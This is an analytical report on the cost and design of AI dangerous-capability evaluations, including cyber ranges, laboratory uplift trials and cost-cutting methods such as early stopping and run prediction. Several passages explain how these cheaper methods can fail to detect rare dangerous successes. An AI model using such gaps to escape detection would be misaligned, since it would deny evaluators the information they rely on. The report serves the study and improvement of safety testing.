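Using unpublished software flaws can make a test harder, because a model can't have learned about them in training. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that someone had asked his firm to build a "hard mode" of a popular cyber benchmark this way. To do so responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

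Ten tasks with one flaw each would therefore cost $0.5–1 million, not including the cost of writing any software. The flaws might not stay useful for long, since a flaw stops being secret once somebody else finds it or the software's maker fixes it. The evaluator would also have to decide whether to tell the maker about each flaw, because doing so would protect users but ruin the task. The figures are Canal's account of market prices, and there is no sign that EquiStamp has bought any flaws.

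Other test designs don't require this purchase. Zero Energy was hard because of its defences, which the two successful models got past by doing original security research. FrontierCyber, a test from the company Irregular, asks models to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its Hard challenges and none of its Elite ones, so at least one cyber test was still hard enough to measure improvement beyond that model. The model solved only 30% of the Medium challenges, which suggests that Irregular's labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

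RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for an attack, so it couldn't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed. Paying one human defender $100 an hour for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run of 15.4 hours would cost $1,540, about nine times as much as the model. An AI defender would probably cost much less, but the result would then depend on the defender's ability as well as the attacker's, so the evaluator would have to measure both.

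## Uplift studies: when the test needs people and a laboratory

High scores on biology questions don't show whether a model can help a beginner in a laboratory, who has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out each step by hand. To find out, an evaluator has to recruit beginners, give some of them access to AI and provide a laboratory. Adding servers doesn't speed this up, because the participants need weeks to do the laboratory work.

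### What an uplift study measures

In a randomised uplift study, researchers randomly choose which participants get AI. If the study is large enough, the two groups will be about equally talented and motivated, so when one succeeds more often than luck can explain, AI is the likely reason. The group without AI, called the control group, normally keeps ordinary internet access, so the comparison measures what AI adds to what people could already find.

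Researchers report the effect as a risk ratio or an odds ratio, which are easy to confuse. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, the risk ratio is 2 (0.20 / 0.10). The odds ratio divides successes by failures in each group before comparing the groups, which gives 2.25 ((0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90)). The two ratios are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

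Unlike a benchmark score, the result of an uplift study depends partly on how well participants get useful answers from the model and apply them. This makes the study closer to real misuse, but a weak result may be due as much to participants' inexperience as to the model's limits.

### The Active Site trial

Most earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

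The participants worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

All 153 participants first took a four-hour course on using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The groups worked in separate rooms, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. The researchers blocked all known AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

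The study relied on staff, checks and approvals, almost none of which a benchmark needs. Two coordinators carried the samples to assessors, who did not know which group had produced each one. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. An ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the protocol, and safety officers oversaw the participants throughout.

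The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that can't replicate by itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
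| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The risk ratio for the main measure is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, though the difference for growing cells came close.

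Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result planned in advance. However, people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Mid-2025 models most likely gave novices modest help.

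### A sample sized for the wrong success rate

The wide intervals come from a planning assumption that failed. To choose the number of participants, researchers must guess how often each group will succeed. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The factor 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Hong and colleagues assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for.

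The control group's actual rate was 6.6%. If AI had doubled it to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 350 people per group, or about 700 in total, to have the same chance of detecting the benefit. That is more than four times as many as took part. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

Other experts also expected too much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

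Active Site had consulted experts and run pilots, but both made the tasks look easier for novices than they were. A small pilot could hardly have shown which completion rate was right. If ten people had worked for the full eight weeks without AI, the chance that none of them completed the core tasks would have been about one in two at the true rate of 6.6% (0.934¹⁰), but still about one in eight at the planned rate of 18.8% (0.812¹⁰). Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer studies in future, and either would raise the cost.

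Active Site planned its trial around a success rate nearly three times the actual one, which left the study too small to answer its main question. Active Site has not published a planned budget, so it is unclear whether the trial also cost more than planned.

### What the participants' notebooks added

A null result in a laboratory could mean that AI can't teach manual skill. The trial's original records seemed to support this explanation for the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the records counted 56 as choosing the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

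In November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They compared participants' requests with their notebooks and found that many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

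The models had often given wrong advice at the earlier stage, which a person could complete entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Repeating the trial could therefore show more uplift, though nobody knows whether the people who chose wrongly would have managed the hands-on work.

### Was money or staff the barrier?

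The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Before the first session, the team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks an experienced team could do this faster. In an essay for METR, he argues that the main obstacle to more trials is finding people to do this work, especially people who can run operations, rather than money, since leading biology benchmarks have cost similar amounts.

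Righetti also argues that most of the costs are fixed and that giving participants another model is straightforward once a study has recruited them. He proposes running a trial perhaps twice a year and using the results to check the faster benchmark tests that developers run before each release. This would work only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

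Staff and money overlap, since four people working for a year at $100 an hour would cost about $830,000, or 44% of the total if the published figure includes their pay. Righetti's point is better understood as being about timing. A funder with $1.9 million could not have bought this trial ready-made in 2025, because almost nobody had run one.

A rough calculation supports his view of fixed costs, at least for novices. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. Active Site hasn't published their hourly pay, but at an illustrative $20 an hour it would come to about $450,000, roughly a quarter of the budget. The study would have needed much of the rest even with fewer participants.

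But a trial can give participants a new model without measuring that model's effect. Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the trial. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. This kept the AI group's tools current at little cost, but the trial produced no separate result for either model. To get one, Active Site would have needed another group of about 75 people, even at the optimistic planned success rates. Paying them $20 an hour would have added roughly $220,000, before any extra laboratory space or supervision.

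### What other practitioners report

Paskov, Wei and colleagues approached 53 people for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a project led from RAND, and interviewed 16 who had run or were running uplift studies. Those studies covered biology, cybersecurity, software, medicine and other fields, and had a median of 110 participants. The interviews are not fully independent of the Active Site trial, because they took place while it was under way, in July and August 2025, and two of the paper's ten authors also worked on it.

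Some of the evidence supports Righetti. Experienced staff were evidently scarce, since ten of the 16 practitioners had worked on only one uplift study and interviewees kept recommending people the researchers had already contacted.

Cost determined who took part in some studies. One practitioner wanted to learn how AI affects legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. This substitution can change what a study measures, since a student may need help that a lawyer doesn't, or miss an error that a lawyer would catch. Every study of misuse relies on substitutes because researchers can't recruit the people of most interest at any price.

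Righetti agrees that studies of experts will be harder than studies of novices. One reason is the cost of participants. If Active Site had paid $100 an hour, the rate used above for specialists, its 22,600 participant-hours would have cost about $2.3 million, more than the entire trial. Staff may well have been the main barrier to a first trial with students, but money could easily become the main barrier to an equally long trial with experts.

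The practitioners also described models that changed without notice during a study. In one case, a model under the same name began refusing more requests, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. If such a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two systems. If it reaches only some of them, the comparison is also less fair. Developers could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, but after an eight-week trial and months of analysis, most users would have moved to a newer model by the time the result was published.

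Repeating the study on the newer model is much harder than re-running a benchmark. One practitioner described reviewers asking for results on another model, which would have required a new group of participants. The earlier control group may not serve for the new comparison either, because people get better at using AI and the ordinary internet changes. The next trial can reuse the laboratory, protocol and trained staff, but it needs new participants. An organisation therefore benefits from spreading the fixed costs Righetti describes mainly if it runs trials regularly.

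### METR's repeat that failed as designed

A control group also needs people willing to work without AI, and they are becoming hard to find in software. METR had this problem when it tried to repeat a study of developer productivity, which it measures because faster software work could speed up AI research.

In the first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

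In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones together contributed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the study's estimates in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but called them an unreliable signal.

| Study and group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
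|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves. In a survey, 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

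Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 80 of them and by 80% on the other 20, an average saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the 20 tasks where AI helps most, the study measures a saving of only 10%. Neither randomisation nor recruiting more developers can correct this, because the withheld tasks are never part of the study.

For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. The time records were also a problem, because some developers worked on other things while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken.

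METR (2026) attributes the withdrawals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but adds that the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Because both changed between the studies, nobody can tell how many developers the old rate would have kept. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, paying the old rate would have added $160,000 to the cost. The study did not produce a reliable answer, and any overrun can't be calculated because METR has published neither a planned nor an actual budget.

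METR considered several new designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose or withhold. It could also have assigned each developer to work always with AI or always without it. That would have stopped people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably have driven away more developers who dislike working without AI.

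METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5's total speed-up would be only 1.8-fold if Opus 4.6 made no difference, but more than fivefold if Opus 4.6 already made people three times as fast.

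### Smaller studies and what they give up

An evaluator who can't afford a trial like Active Site's can test fewer people or leave out the laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested fewer people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave each up to two attempts at a basic three-day procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

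Four of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with three of the five without it. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour half the time. With groups of five, only a very large difference, such as five successes against one, would be hard to attribute to chance. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices can do alone.

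Even if all ten participants had used both attempts in full, at eight hours a day, they would have spent 480 hours in the laboratory, about 2% of the Active Site total. This small scale let the researchers watch everyone closely. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, they noticed it often told people to press red buttons that did not exist. They could not have learned from a success rate why those people were confused.

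Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that small studies should aim to describe how AI changes people's work rather than test for statistical significance. Their procedure was so easy that it didn't separate the groups well, the opposite of Active Site's problem. They expect that finding a realistic and suitably difficult procedure would take an "immense investment" in trying out candidates on volunteers. Because even modest studies take weeks to months, they don't consider such studies practical for every new release.

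Leaving out the laboratory saves more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

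AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

The control group was also harder to monitor than in a supervised laboratory. Zhang and colleagues tracked the use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. Some participants found published test questions online, so the team stopped collecting data on one question set early. On one task the control group scored slightly higher than the AI group, 58% against 53%, perhaps because everyone had received the key research paper and did not need help finding it.

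| Study | Participants | Time per person | Result with AI and without | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Up to 156 hours | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks | Speed, and separate results for each model |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Up to two attempts at a three-day task | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 completed the procedure | Statistical power, and a test of unaided novices |
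| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Over 17% and about 5% accuracy | All hands-on work, and firm control over outside AI use |

Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both gave novices o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but the digital study found a large benefit and the laboratory trial found no significant one. The tasks and participants differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of hands-on work. Still, predicting the laboratory result from the digital one would have been misleading. Part of the laboratory failure did begin with wrong advice on a screen. A digital study that included choosing materials might have caught that part, but not the mistakes people made once they started the physical work.

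## Methods that lower the cost and what they give up

Researchers can now sharply cut the cost of many tests without changing which model ranks first. Most of their methods skip questions, repeats or steps whose results are easy to predict. Safety evaluators are often looking for results that nobody would have predicted, so a method that suits a leaderboard may be a poor choice for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

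### How three questions can replace a thousand

Suppose four models answer 1,000 questions, with these results:

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 100 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 60 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 40 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 200 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Full score | 800 | 760 | 700 | 600 |

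One question from each of the three middle rows gives the models scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which ranks them in the same order. The other 997 questions repeat information these three already provide. But if the three questions were picked at random, about half the time (0.8³ = 51%) they would all come from the first and last rows, and the models would tie.

Real questions overlap less neatly, but early researchers still found large savings. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recounts that in 2023, Perlitz and colleagues found HELM could rank models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computing and then uses more on the leading ones. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A third, Anchor Points, ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt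 using just 1 to 30 examples.

Choosing the right questions requires first running the full test on many models, and the choice reflects what those models could do. A fifth model that matched A but also answered 50 of the last 200 questions would score 850 on the full test and tie with A on the short one. The short test would miss this new ability because its questions were chosen using models that lacked it.

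### Agent tasks leave less to cut

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight agent benchmarks with between 45 and 307 tasks each. A benchmark with 50 tasks can't shrink 100-fold, and every task that remains still needs a full run. The tasks also overlapped little. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between agents' results on one task and their results on another was 0.03.

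Ndzomga's method keeps the tasks that agents have solved 30% to 70% of the time. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but about 0.02 when *p* is 2%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test roughly two to three times cheaper. The typical saving per agent ranged from $10 on τ-bench to $189 on Online Mind2Web.

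The rankings stayed close to those from the full test, with an average correlation of 0.93 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates of the full score were less reliable. Even with the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, they explained 90% of the variation between agents when the scaffolds were familiar and 65% when they were not.

The method needs about 5 to 10 full runs of the benchmark to get started and closer to 15 for stable results. A big jump in ability can make the chosen tasks useless, so Ndzomga recommends a full run after such a jump. An evaluator of frontier models would therefore often have to pay for the full test anyway.

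Careful selection may not be worth the effort. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a finding that simple random sampling is hard to beat, particularly for systems nobody has tested before. In Ndzomga's data, random samples did nearly as well on average on several benchmarks, but a single sample could do badly. On Online Mind2Web, the correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 across samples.

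Evaluators can also learn more from each run by recording the quantity the grading code measures, not just whether the run passed. In one task in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), every run passed, but one model made the program 10.9 times faster and the others only 1.3 times. A pass/fail score discards that difference. Recording the measured quantity separated four of six pairs of models, while pass/fail results separated three. The gain is small, but the grading code was already taking the measurement.

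When a test requires training models, almost none of the work can be skipped. To evaluate one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, a researcher trains it on each dataset at five different settings, for 12 hours per setting. This takes 960 hours on a high-end graphics processor and costs about $2,400. Each of the 80 training runs produces a different model, and the test measures those models. The researcher can save money by dropping datasets, but then learns nothing about how the design performs on them.

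OpenAI's cheaper version of PaperBench costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500. It checks the code an agent writes but doesn't run it, so it can't show whether the agent reproduced the paper's results.

### Why a good ranking can miss a rare success

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of its runs. An evaluator who does ten runs has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no successes, the same result as for a model that can't do the task at all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs 149 runs.

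AISI paid an average of $10 per run with a large token budget. At that price, ten runs on each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost $7,100, and 149 runs on each would cost about $106,000. Few evaluators would pay for 149 runs of every task, and doing so to produce a ranking would waste money, because a 2% success rate on one task barely changes the average score.

Methods designed for ranking can make the problem worse because they can drop the hardest tasks, which may matter most for a danger threshold. Ndzomga's filter, for example, drops any task that agents solve 2% of the time. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks instead, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the filter.

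Skipping repeats can also hide rare abilities. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page of documentation for the Inspect software, suggests skipping the remaining repeats of a question once a model has answered it consistently, right or wrong. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, an evaluator who stops after three failures will miss that ability 94% of the time.

Stopping after successes is much safer. If the evaluator only needs to know whether a model can ever do a task, one verified success is enough. A task that the model solves half the time then needs two runs on average, and the evaluator can spend the money saved on tasks with no successes yet.

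### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that decides during a test how many more attempts to make. The evaluator supplies tasks in random order, a planned number of repeats and a target precision. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops when

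θ_U − θ_L < δ

where θ_U and θ_L are the top and bottom of the interval and δ is the target width. By default, the interval has a 97% probability of containing the true rate and δ is 0.05, or five percentage points. The tool also stops if more data has ceased to narrow the interval. It applies these rules to each task and to the whole group of tasks, so it can end one task's repeats or the entire test.

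Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten repeats. Pilditch ran every test to the end and compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

The settings favoured large savings because they used public question sets and writing tasks, with no long agent runs. Ten repeats also leave more to cut than the six METR uses. Savings were largest for scores on a continuous scale, averaging 95%, compared with 73% for pass/fail scores, which carry less information per attempt.

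One of the tests would have stopped after 54 attempts, leaving at least 146 of its 200 tasks untried. Stopping early does little harm if the evaluator wants an average score. But if just one of the 200 tasks could reveal a dangerous ability, the evaluator would have at least a 73% chance of never trying it.

The tool includes a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, so it collects more data. The nine main tests never triggered this safeguard, so Pilditch checked it on simulated data with a success rate of about 1%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued to 910 attempts, and its estimate was much closer to the true rate.

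In that simulation, however, Pilditch had set the safeguard to start when the estimate was below 10%, instead of the default 1%. At the default, an early estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered the safeguard, so the test might have stopped just as early. Safety evaluators should probably raise this threshold above the default. They can first use the tool in "shadow mode", where it reports when it would have stopped the test but lets it continue.

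### Predicting how a run will end

Besides repeats, evaluations can waste tokens on runs whose outcome is already clear. AISI expects that beyond some budget, extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to recognise and stop these runs, as well as runs that have clearly succeeded. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45.

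EarlyEval needs a large collection of finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark, with their outcomes. It uses these to train two small programs, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure. After every step, each program calculates a probability from how often the agent has edited files, repeated itself or hit errors, from the text of its actions and, where available, from the correct solution. If either probability reaches a preset threshold, such as 95%, EarlyEval halts the run and records the predicted outcome.

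Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 runs, each time predicting the results of an agent excluded from the training data. The table shows the thresholds they recommend for each benchmark. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Runs halted as failures | Share of those that would have succeeded | Successes lost per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
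| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 95% | 26% | 14% | 3% | 5 |
| TerminalBench (command line), new model | 90% | 25% | 19% | 11% | 20 |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 85% | 18% | 11% | 8% | 9 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 90% | 23% | 28% | 3% | 9 |

These errors are tolerable for comparing agents, because success rates moved by about two percentage points or less on average and the rankings barely changed. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the 20 lost successes could be the most important results, because they are runs in which the agent looked certain to fail and then recovered. The newest models may well recover like this more often than the older models that supplied the training data, since AISI found that the newest models gain the most from long runs.

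An evaluator could avoid losing successes by halting only the runs that EarlyEval predicts will succeed. But that would save 11% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified and almost none on the other benchmarks. Shi and colleagues don't recommend the method for official scores, and it can't work on a new benchmark with no past runs.

### Forecasting an expensive test from a cheap one

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, skip the agent runs altogether. They start with 14 models that have known scores on four agent benchmarks and on 19 ordinary question sets. For each agent benchmark, they select the 100 questions whose results best track the agent scores, then fit a formula:

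predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each *x* is the model's result on one question, and each *w* is that result's weight. The formula is simplified, since the full method combines two such predictions. The method has no stopping rule because a new model only has to answer the 100 questions.

Song and colleagues left out each model in turn and predicted its score from the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the method ranked about 84% of model pairs correctly. Running a random sample of the agent tasks to get equally good predictions cost about 100 times as much. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19, while questions from most of the 19 sets cost less than two cents each.

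Predictions with small errors can still rank models incorrectly. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 2.1 points but ordered only 79% of pairs of models correctly, presumably because many of the models had similar scores.

The choice of questions is also odd, since 65 of the 100 used to predict SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test of software repair, involve images. The 100 questions happened to separate the 14 models well, but they may not do so for a model with a different mix of skills. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike those they used.

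A developer can use such forecasts to decide which of many trial versions to test fully. But the forecasts are much weaker evidence of safety. A forecast gives an expected average and no transcripts, so it can't reveal an attack that an agent would have found in a real run.

### Sharing results instead of repeating tests

An AI company, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same test on the same model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all compression methods combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, because two teams that share one run halve their total cost, while Ndzomga's filter typically removes 58% of the tasks. But sharing loses no precision, and evaluators can combine it with filtering.

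Evaluators can reuse a result only if they know how it was produced. LLaMA 65B, for example, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because two teams used different testing software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format that records who ran a test, which model and settings they used, and what the score means. Converters translate the logs of popular tools, including Inspect, into this format. By May 2026, the project's public database held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

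Most of the potential is in the detailed logs, which the format doesn't require. Ndzomga's filter needs data on which agent solved which task, and most benchmarks don't publish this. EarlyEval needs the full text of each run.

Transcripts from safety evaluations often should not be published in full. A transcript of a successful cyberattack may contain a working exploit, and one from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions. Even a harmless transcript can reveal a private task and its solution.

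Evaluators could instead publish a table of successes and failures with the tasks identified only by number. The table would be enough to choose tasks for ranking, but outsiders couldn't use it to train EarlyEval or check whether a success came from cheating. A few trusted organisations could exchange the full logs privately, but this would bring back some of the access controls and security work that sharing was meant to avoid.

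Sharing also helps least just before a new model is released, because no one except perhaps the developer has results for it yet. An outside evaluator who reuses the developer's results is no longer providing an independent check.

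## How often plans are exceeded and what the published record can show

Examples of expensive or troubled evaluations, however well documented, don't show how often safety evaluations exceed their plans. A rate requires a list of evaluations that somebody chose before knowing how they would turn out, with a planned and an actual cost for each:

overrun rate = evaluations that cost more than planned / all evaluations on the list

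No such list appears to be public, and it would need to be fairly long. If half of 30 evaluations went over budget, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. With 100 evaluations, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%. The list would also have to include abandoned evaluations, because an evaluator who stops early may stay within budget but get no result.

### Where planned and actual figures appear together

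Active Site preregistered its laboratory trial, which means it published the design before collecting data. Hong and colleagues report both what the team planned and what it changed. After the sessions ended, but before the team knew which group had produced which samples, it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original threshold. Readers can therefore check the trial's sample and success criteria against the plan, but not its cost, because METR (2026) gives only the actual figure.

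Grant records have the opposite gap. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, lists awards of $517,693 over two years for a test of AI agents on data-science tasks and $397,350 for a test of whether agents can speed up AI research. The grant pages don't show what either project eventually cost.

The clearest case with both figures comes from Manifund, a website where grant applicants publish their budgets. Peters, the founder of Lyptus Research, asked for $32,000, including $2,000 for model use, to evaluate dangerous capabilities for three months from November 2025. *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons* reports that Peters dropped that plan as too broad and then raised another $41,000. Lyptus published its study of cyber time horizons in April 2026, according to Manifund's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*.

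The two grants came to $73,000, but the work cost about $90,000. A third grant covered the overrun of roughly $17,000, or 23%. Model use cost about $10,000. Measuring the overrun against the original $32,000 would greatly overstate it, because much of the increase came from expanding the study. The first proposal included at most a trial with one paid expert, and the published study tested ten. About $20,000 of the total also went on earlier research, travel and conferences rather than the published study.

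System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, can leave out even basic details of a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it was often hard to tell from the cards what an uplift study had involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Public tenders and audits may be more useful, since a buyer normally agrees a price in advance.

### Three classes of evidence

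The table sorts the cases by whether the evidence gives both a planned and an actual figure, an actual figure alone, or only testimony.

| Case | Class of evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research's cyber study | Planned and actual | About 23% over two grants, after scope growth |
| Active Site's recruitment | Planned and actual | As planned: 153 people for a target of 150 |
| AISI's larger token budgets | Planned and actual, but the plan was a cap | Over 92% of runs stayed under the cap on four of five benchmarks |
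| Early stopping with optstop | Planned and actual, in a simulation | 57% to 97% fewer attempts than planned |
| Active Site's spending | Actual only | High cost: $1.9 million |
| METR's time-horizon evaluations | Actual only | Typically at least one to two weeks, with no known overrun |
| AISI's July 2026 cyber evaluation | Actual only, for calendar time | Unplanned rebuilding over about nine weeks |
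| Building the Zero Energy cyber range | Actual only | Five months |
| Running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Actual only | Cheap: about $2,000 for 12 runs |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Actual only | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs |
| Cheapest agent on ScienceAgentBench | Actual only | Very cheap: $0.19 for 102 tasks |
| Anthropic's work on BBQ | Actual only, plus testimony | One engineer for a week, harder than expected |
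| Anthropic's help for outside auditors | Testimony only | Overrun of unknown size |
| Anthropic's use of MMLU | Testimony only | Routine: usable "off the shelf" |
| METR's second productivity study | Testimony only | Unreliable result, so METR is changing the design |
| Laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues | Testimony only | Such studies can take months to plan and run |
| Harder cyber test described by Axios | Testimony only | $50,000–$100,000 for each unpublished flaw |

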